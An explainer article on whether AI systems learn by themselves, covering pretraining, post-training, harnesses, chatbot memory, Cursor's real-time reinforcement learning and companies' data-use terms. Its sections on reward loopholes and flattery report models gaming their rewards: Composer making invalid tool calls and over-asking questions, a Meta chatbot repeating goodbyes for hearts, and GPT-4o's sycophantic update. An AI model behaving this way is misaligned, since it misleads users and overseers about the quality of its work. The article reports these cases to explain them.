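# Do AI systems improve by learning on their own, and how much recent progress comes from data they generate?

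## What the claim says, and how a model is trained and released

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on such models. These systems have become much more capable since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a common explanation is that AI keeps learning and improving by itself.

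Some journalists and people who build AI systems give versions of that explanation. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Associated Press writers Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay wrote that the prospect of models "teaching themselves autonomously" was drawing closer. They also quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, as saying "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop". Donevan, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?*, raised the possibility of models developing better models "without human involvement".

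Ordinary users tend to think of a chatbot learning from their own conversations. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, wondered whether a chatbot's memory worked by "taking past chat data, re-labeling it" and feeding it back into training. Participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) doubted whether opting out of training stopped a chatbot from learning from what they typed. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about users who had spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to train a better bot. He told them they had wasted their time, because each new chat at that time kept nothing from earlier ones.

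Musk was talking about how xAI builds each new Grok, while the interview participant was talking about what happens to a chat history. Telling these two mechanisms apart takes some knowledge of how a model is made.

### From training data to a model in service

A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its internal units influences the others. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, cites an estimate that Google's Gemini 3 Pro has about a trillion weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how wrong it is and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error next time.

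The first and broadest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Before it begins, developers and hired data workers collect the text, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information and can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

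That happens in post-training, which is all the training that follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The base model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates each one, and the training software adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. This doesn't require anyone to write out the right answer, but someone has to decide what earns a high score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a model of people's preferences. With verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. OpenAI combines many such signals, such as whether the answer is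 correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and its staff set how much each one counts.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots, and one of these becomes the product. In the system card (a public test report) for its September 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it tested several snapshots during training and based its final risk judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In 2025, OpenAI described putting a candidate through sets of test questions, safety tests, long informal conversations with experienced staff, and then a trial with a small share of users.

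People decide whether to release a model, and they can get it wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that had done well on test questions and pleased trial users, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and within days OpenAI put an earlier version back into service. A release is a checkpoint that a developer has chosen, tested and put into service under a name, and that the developer can withdraw.

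Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. During inference, the model reads its context, which is all the text available to it while it answers, including the conversation so far, any documents, and instructions the developer has placed at the top. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly 25 novels in its context, according to Transformer. Reading the context does not change the model's weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, summarises the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It adds that models such as Claude and GPT-4 learn nothing from their conversations while deployed.

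User feedback can change a model's weights, but only through later training. As Transformer points out, telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights at that moment. However, OpenAI keeps the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people click in ChatGPT, and it used them as one of the scoring signals when it trained the ill-fated April update. The ratings affected the model people used only after engineers had included them in a training run and the company had released the result.

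Product names are a poor guide to whether a model has changed. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI shipped five major updates under the name GPT-4o, each with new post-training. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have different names but identical weights, and differ in the safeguards around them. ChatGPT is a system made up of one or more models and a harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. When ChatGPT improves, the cause may be new weights or new software around the old ones.

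Developers can release a new version of a model without training it again from scratch. Transformer overstates the matter when it says that they must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. The GPT-4o updates consisted of fresh post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers keeping models current through further fine-tuning (additional training on smaller, chosen datasets) to avoid repeating pretraining. This is part of why improvement can look continuous from outside. Releases can follow one another quickly, and companies do not always announce them. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update, because it expected the change to be subtle.

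### Four processes behind one phrase

With the stages in view, "AI gets better by itself" can refer to at least four processes.

| Process | What changes | How long it lasts | Who starts it | Who decides to ship it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting within a session | The context; the weights stay the same | Until the session ends, or longer if the harness saves notes | The user, by typing or uploading | Nobody; there is no new model to ship |
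| Changing the weights from use | The weights of the model in service, or of its next version | Until further training or a rollback | The developer, who collects the feedback and runs the training | The developer; under fully continual learning, nobody |
| Training a later model on text or attempts that models produced | The weights of the later model | As long as that model is in use, and beyond if its output trains another | The developer | The developer |
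| AI systems doing the research and engineering | The code, data and methods behind the next model | As long as developers keep using them | Staff, who set the task or the overall goal | The developer |

Companies sometimes describe updates prompted by use in words that suggest the model is teaching itself. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks, xAI credited its millions of users with helping it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved", according to CBS News. The statement describes users exposing faults and the company fixing them. Researchers reserve the term "continual learning" for weights that keep changing after release as new experience comes in, which does not happen in most released models.

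Training on model-made data, called synthetic data, is routine by comparison. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" in the training data for Fable 5.1, along with web text and public and private datasets. Synthetic data includes the data used in distillation, where one model learns to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A model's attempts during reinforcement learning also count, since the model produces the text it learns from.

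The recent news stories are mostly about AI systems doing AI research, which even specialists describe inconsistently. Huamani and Ortutay found that some leading companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement as "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. The loose kind has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that people already use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The strict kind had not happened by September 2026. Anthropic reported that month that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. In a system card from the same month, the company described Mythos 5.1 as "not close to substituting for" its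 research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. These statements are compatible because the job of a senior researcher includes deciding which tasks to set, as well as completing them.

### Three meanings of "on its own"

Much of the disagreement about self-improvement arises because "on its own" can mean without new human data, without human decisions, or without a new release. A process can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

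A model that practises mathematics against an automatic checker may need hardly any new solutions written by people, so it comes close to improving without new human data. But engineers still pick the problems, build the checker, start and stop the run and choose which checkpoint to keep, and the public gets nothing until there is a release. A model can adapt within a conversation without a new release, but most of what it adapts to is material the user has just supplied. If an AI agent planned and ran an entire training project without any human decisions, which no one had reported by September 2026, it might still buy newly written text from human experts to train on. The resulting model would also still reach the public as a new release.

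So when someone says "it learns by itself," it is useful to ask what people have stopped doing. Three everyday cases show how much the answer varies.

Suppose a chatbot greets a user by name on Thursday because she mentioned the name on Monday. The harness saved a short note and placed it in the context of the later conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, reproduces such notes, which are ordinary sentences about the user. One records that the person relies on ChatGPT for advice because of limited access to doctors. The University of Sydney (2025) describes this kind of remembering as happening in the application, while the model itself stays the same. Saving the note required no release, and nobody at the company decided anything about this user. The information came entirely from her, and if she deletes the note, a new conversation starts without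 the name. Although this looks like learning, the model has not become better at anything, and no other user's chatbot has gained from the exchange.

A new version that is better at mathematics is a harder case, because several processes may have contributed. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains of this sort to training models to write out explicit reasoning steps and letting them work for longer on each question. The training changed the models' weights, and some of it used the models' own attempts. The longer working time is extra computation during inference, which can raise a score without changing the weights. AI-written code may also have helped to run the training. Anthropic's description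 of its training data lists the kinds of data but not their proportions, so outsiders can't directly tell how much each process contributed to a higher score. Saying that a model "taught itself mathematics" is partly true if it means that people wrote few of the solutions, but developers still chose the training, tested the result and put it into service.

The last case is a coding assistant whose behavior changes overnight. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines two forms of an assistant called CodeBot. In the ordinary form, users work with the same weights for months while the developers gather feedback, then train, test and release a second version. In the continual form, the weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, so by month six CodeBot is a different model from the one the evaluators tested.

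An overnight update could sit between the two. The company might collect the day's accepted and rejected suggestions, train a new checkpoint on them, test it and swap it in by morning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does much the same in short cycles with its Composer model. This is a fast series of releases under one name, trained on data from people at work. People make fewer of the decisions if a script, rather than an engineer, checks the test results, but someone still wrote the script and set the pass mark.

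A chatbot's behaviour can also change while the model's weights stay the same. On the night of Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's context, to reduce the worst of GPT-4o's flattery. On Monday it began withdrawing the flattering version and replacing the weights, which took about 24 hours. A user who found ChatGPT less fawning early that Monday than on Saturday could have been talking to the same model with different instructions.

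## What changes between releases while the model itself stays the same

OpenAI's Sunday-night fix to GPT-4o changed the chatbot's standing instructions but not its weights. A company can also give a finished model a tool, such as web search or a program that runs code. It can retrieve documents and place them in the context, so that a model trained in January can use a software library released in March. It can also let the model write more reasoning before it answers, which usually improves the answer but always takes more computation.

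A company can also change which model answers a question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sends some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model. Adjusting the router changes the answers people get even if both models stay the same. The company can also change the serving software, which spreads the model over many chips and picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. Changes to the router or this software can suddenly make a service better or worse.

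### How a chatbot remembers

Memory features look more like learning than anything else on that list. The model itself often writes short notes, like the one that recorded a user's name, and the harness may also save the text of whole chats. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model can consult much as it would a web link or an attached file.

When the user starts a new conversation, the harness may put every saved sentence from this store at the top of the context, or it may search for sentences that match the user's question and add only those. The model then answers the question using the added sentences.

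Deleting a note undoes the "learning" because the model itself didn't change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with harmful patterns that training has put into the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. But the deletion has to cover every copy, because a chatbot that can search old conversations may still find the fact in the chat it came from.

Long working sessions rely on a rougher kind of memory. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a harness in which a model reads files, edits them and runs commands. When the context is nearly full, Codex has the model summarise the conversation, then clears the context and starts again with the summary at the top, a process OpenAI calls compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an investigation of user complaints by the head of Codex and his team, found that performance fell as the number of compactions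 in a session rose. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, so Codex could have become worse for some users simply because more of their work was passing through summaries. One of the team's fixes was to stop Codex from making summaries of summaries.

### One model, two harnesses

The effect of a harness, the software around a model, is clearest when the harness changes and the model stays the same. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research papers. Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, a results page from a university group that tests agents, reports that the model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the harness the group had been using for the test, and 33% with a general-purpose one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, the same model scored 78%. The group's *CORE-Bench Hard* page reports that the gap grew after graders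 corrected a few errors, and it now lists the benchmark as solved. However, the older Claude Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The jump therefore came from how well Claude Code suited Opus 4.5, and another model might not have gained from the same switch.

Claude Code and CORE-Agent differ in many ways at once, so that comparison can't show which feature helped. *Same Model, Different Harness*, an August 2026 study that Future AGI summarises, was more controlled. The researchers gave a model 169 programming tasks and a small context window. Their modified harness shortened the results of earlier tool use as the context filled up, and stepped in when the model stalled or repeated itself. With it, the model completely solved 72 tasks, up from 43. Three other models also improved with the same harness, though it wasn't adjusted for any of them. Shortening the context was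 likely to help a lot in this study because the window was so small.

Other comparisons have found much smaller differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared harnesses including Goose, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode on two models, and found that changing the harness changed the share of tasks a given model solved by at most eight percentage points. Most of those differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per solved task varied far more, with some harnesses using up to 40 times as many as others.

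Which harness works better can also depend on the task. In LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.6 points higher in a harness called Pi than in Claude Code on short biology tasks, but 4.8 points higher in Claude Code on long ones. LatchBio attributes the differences to working habits that each harness sets, such as planning the work and checking the answer. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a less successful habit. In a task with a limited number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code used most of them through an automated script that didn't print the results.

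Companies often update a model and its harness together. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 model, that it updated the Codex harness at the same time, and that the combination completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous model did in the existing product. Readers can't tell from that figure how much of the gain came from the new weights.

### When a service seems to get worse

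Users have complained for years that a model they relied on was getting worse. In 2023 the complaints were about GPT-4, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to confirm them. The researchers gave the March and June versions of the model 500 primes and 500 composites, asked whether each number was prime, and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The June version called almost every number composite. It also left out the step-by-step reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

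These were different checkpoints under one product name, so the model changed as well as the service. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study didn't show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. They distinguished capability, which a model gets mostly from pretraining, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change a great deal. A model may be able to do something and still fail to do it in response to a particular prompt.

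They were responding to the study's first version, which had tested only primes. When they also tested 500 composites, the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite". With only primes in the test, this change in the default answer had looked like a collapse in mathematical skill.

The later, balanced test does not entirely settle the dispute, because it used easier composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Still, the balanced test showed a real loss for anyone relying on the step-by-step prompt, which added 24 points to GPT-4's accuracy in March and almost nothing in June. That fits a change in how the model responded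 to instructions, and a different prompt might have restored the old performance.

The distinction was little comfort to people who had built products on GPT-4. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that when a model's behaviour changes without notice, the whole application built on it starts misbehaving. Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, suspected that users were mostly noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

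Novelty wearing off can't explain what happened to Claude two years later. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traced a month of complaints to three faults in the serving software:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go astray. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a much worse time than others.
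- On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty setting on some servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions, and obvious errors in code.
- In the same week, new code for choosing words exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable next words, and the bug sometimes made it discard the most probable one of all. The model had computed a sensible next word and the software threw it away.

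Anthropic's usual tests missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could look at. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline to the harness. Staff had lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium in March because long pauses made the program look frozen. Their tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A bug was also deleting Claude's earlier reasoning. Engineers had meant to clear it once after a session had been idle for an hour, but the software then kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Finally, a new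 line in the system prompt told the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words or fewer. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time to measure each one's effect, and one test showed a 3% drop from this line.

OpenAI has found smaller causes. In October 2025 Tibo reported no single large fault behind the complaints about Codex. Besides compaction, the team found slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. In September 2026, after users complained about GPT-6 Astra, he announced more fixes, as reported in Chinese by Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). OpenAI had removed some misconfigured servers and switched off a context-management experiment that had made the model stop early or reply to old messages for an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 users.

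These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check only parts of them. But they include embarrassing details, such as Anthropic's admission that its staff could not at first reproduce what users reported.

### Telling which part changed

A dated snapshot is a checkpoint that a developer keeps available under a fixed name, such as GPT-4-0613 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A plain name like GPT-4 can serve as an alias, which the developer points at whichever snapshot it currently recommends. When the developer moves the alias, software that calls it gets different weights without any change to its own code. Calling the dated snapshot instead avoids this only while the developer keeps that snapshot available. AI as Normal Technology pointed out that in 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months.

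Users can also investigate changes by saving a set of prompts with known good answers and sending them regularly to one snapshot through the API, the interface other programs use to call the model. This bypasses the chat app's instructions, memory and tools. If the API results hold steady while the app gets worse, the likely cause is the harness. That reasoning would have worked in April 2026, when the faults were in Claude Code and related products and the API was unaffected. If the old snapshot performs as before but the alias performs differently, the alias has probably moved to new weights.

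The method is weaker against serving faults like those of August 2025, which affected some API requests while the snapshot stayed the same. Chance is another problem. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a few disappointing sessions are very weak evidence of a decline. If a change lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%, a user would need about 2,900 independent attempts before the change and another 2,900 after it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test.

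Records of past work can help users detect these changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Her logs were good evidence that its behaviour had changed, but only someone with access to Anthropic's code could identify the settings responsible. Ordinary users can at least compare the date of a change with the app's version history and with public incident pages such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), which logged the September faults as engineers worked on them.

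### Notes in place of new weights

If text in the context can change a model's behaviour this much, perhaps a model could learn a job without any change to its weights. After each task, it would add a few facts, such as which language a client prefers, to notes it reads every time, and save the details in files it could look up later. Many programmers already keep instruction files of this kind for their coding agents. Models have been able to learn tasks from examples in their context since GPT-3 in 2020, and several can now hold one or two million tokens. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects scaling up such systems to give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it".

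The argument for storing facts about a particular workplace in notes rather than in the model's weights is strong. People can read the notes, correct them and keep them inside the company. A newer model can also use the same notes, whereas weights adjusted for one customer would need adjusting again with every release.

Instructions written for one model can work badly with a later one. The problems that OpenAI fixed in September 2026 included some with "skills" (saved instructions for particular kinds of work) that users had written for earlier models. With Astra, some of these skills were triggered too often or stopped the model from checking its own work, according to Sina. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their skill descriptions, instruction files and prompts so that they don't fill the context with unnecessary text.

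Every note the harness inserts also takes up space in the model's context window and adds to the processing cost. The model may also bring up a stored fact where it is irrelevant. If a model has a window of a million tokens, needs half of it for the task and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day, it runs out of room in 50 days. Cutting the notes to 1,000 tokens a day extends that to 500 days, but then someone, or the model, has to choose well what to leave out.

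Skills are harder to write down than facts. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 could already describe how to test whether a number is prime by dividing it by every prime up to its square root. In the answers Narayanan and Kapoor examined, it listed those primes correctly but then gave a verdict without doing the divisions. A note describing the procedure would have added nothing, and the model needed either a calculator or further training.

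## Products that retrain their model on what users do

To train its model further, a company needs to know which of the model's answers were good. Users show this when they keep a suggestion, delete it or complain about it. Among companies that have published details, Cursor, the maker of the code editor mentioned earlier, has gone furthest in training its models on these reactions. It did so first with a small model that completes code, and then with a much larger one that works as an agent.

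### Training Cursor Tab to suggest less

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of acceptances and rejections to train on. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say they wanted to show fewer wrong suggestions, because these distract people. Sometimes no model could predict what the programmer will do next, so it is better to suggest nothing.

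One solution is a filter outside the model. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a small formula with 11 inputs to score each situation and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change its own model's weights.

Cursor's engineers illustrate the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Training pushes the model to suggest something only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The engineers choose this threshold, although the clicks come from users. The actual reward is more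 complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement seems to have come from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

This kind of training works best on data from the current version of the model, which researchers call "on-policy" data. The calculation behind each update assumes that the current model made the suggestions being scored. After an update, the model makes different suggestions, which no user has judged yet. Further training on the old clicks could keep penalising behaviour that the model no longer shows. Cursor can get on-policy data only by releasing each new checkpoint to users. For Tab, releasing a checkpoint and collecting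 the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's agent model, reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor's answer, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, was to add training on real sessions:

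1. Cursor puts a checkpoint into service for people who use its Auto setting, which picks a model for them.
2. The editor records how people respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training software calculates how to adjust the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, to look for anything that has got worse.
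5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting data from it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could work with several versions of Composer in a single day.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it gave no starting rates or sample sizes. If 80 of every 100 edits had stayed before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to about 82. The gain is modest for one user, but it is a real improvement in people's experience with the product, which a benchmark score can't show.

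People still design most of this loop. They decide which reactions count as good or bad and how much each matters, choose the tests, and set the conditions for deployment. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, would not describe its reward in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives some examples of rewards and penalties from the simulated part of the training. Staff rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised the model for leaving its to-do lists unfinished. When Composer started putting long passages of reasoning into code comments, they could add another reward to discourage it.

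Cassano also explained why Cursor can't drop the simulations and train only on users. People won't use a bad model, so it has to be good before it can get feedback. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times and the training software can compare the attempts, but a real user gives it one attempt, and a strange answer spoils that person's work. Expensive chips also sit idle while Cursor waits for users to react. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the computing infrastructure, called training on users "the cherry on top".

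Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which had already done most of the pretraining. Cursor continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The gain over Kimi was much smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, where Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Moonshot's own figure for Kimi was 73.0%. Cursor had trained Composer 2 inside its own harness for the kind of work its customers do.

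Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, so the weight changes that Composer 1.5 had gained from users' reactions did not carry over directly to either model. Cursor could reuse its data and what its engineers had learned, but it had to restart the five-hour updates on a new set of weights. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

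### Loopholes in the reward

Twice, Composer's behaviour drifted towards something that the reward favoured and Cursor did not want. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw out any example that contained an invalid call, so these calls brought no penalty. On tasks that Composer was likely to fail, ordinary attempts usually did bring a penalty, so training made them less likely and invalid calls more common. Training can produce this result without any intention on Composer's part, though Jackson and colleagues describe the invalid calls as deliberate. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

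In the other case, Composer asked too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but asking a question instead could not. Composer began to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky. Cursor wanted it to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward never made another question a worse choice than a risky edit. The rate of edits would have kept falling steeply if staff had not noticed and changed the reward.

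Cursor's engineers argue that real users make reward gaming harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer with work to finish gets annoyed, and the complaint works like a bug report. The argument has some merit, but engineers still had to fix both faults by working out what the reward was encouraging and rewriting it. The argument also assumes that users dislike the behaviour, and with chatbots they often like it.

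### Hearts, thumbs and flattery

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that Meta AI users put on about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained one model to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions to reward the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with a version trained without the heart reward, the version that gave it a small weight received 9.7% more hearts. The version that gave it a larger weight received 28% more, or about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

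But helpfulness scores fell by 4% in the milder version and 16% in the stronger one. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the stronger version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This was a single experiment, not a continuous loop like Cursor's, but it clearly shows how training can teach a model a habit that accompanies user satisfaction without causing it.

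OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached far more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on what had gone wrong. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined the new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

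A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users can favour answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings then makes the model more likely to agree, whether or not the user is right. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and said that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, so it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much of the flattery the ratings alone caused.

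OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it either, and some of them were more worried about a change in tone. The trial with a small group of users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these.

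OpenAI monitored the new version for two days before concluding that something was wrong. After withdrawing it, the company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let personality or honesty problems block a release, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. When a company updates its model every five hours, people have even less time to notice that it feels slightly off, so the company depends more on having the right automatic tests in place beforehand.

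### Chats that wait for a later release

Most consumer chats can influence a model only more slowly. The company stores the conversation and may include it in the training data for a later model, which it releases after the usual testing. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data.

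The three largest American chatbot developers publish their consumer terms on their websites. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* cover the main choices, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains how long the company keeps the data. Google's rules are in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying questions and answers, last updated in August 2026.

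| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company may train on ordinary chats | When "Improve the model for everyone" is on, which is the default for Free, Plus and Pro | When the user allows it | When "Keep Activity" is on |
| Private mode that keeps a chat out of model training | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| What happens if the user sends feedback | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep Activity" off |
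| How long the company keeps the data | Up to 30 days for temporary chats; regular chats stay in the user's history | Five years for chats the user lets it train on, and up to five for feedback | 18 months by default, and up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

In March 2025, Google described an earlier form of its setting, called Gemini Apps Activity, as on by default for adults.

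Opting out of training has exceptions that are easy to miss. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the entire conversation can become available for training. Codex has a separate setting for material from the user's coding environment. Anthropic may use conversations its systems flag for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, whatever the user chose. Google's settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Business customers have different terms, and by default OpenAI does not train on what they type or on what developers send through its API.

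These documents state what companies may do with conversations, but not which chats went into which model or how much better it became as a result. Google describes one part of the process, which involves a good deal of human work. Reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses. Some of what looks like a chatbot learning from its users is therefore the result of paid reviewers' corrections.

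### Documented loops and rumoured ones

Cursor's frequent updates are unusual. In their account of Tab, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other developers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and give users a new model only in named releases every few months. The basic technique is public, though. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to some open-source training software, shows how to build a small version of the Tab loop. The software records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else. The guide is a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that another product learns this way.

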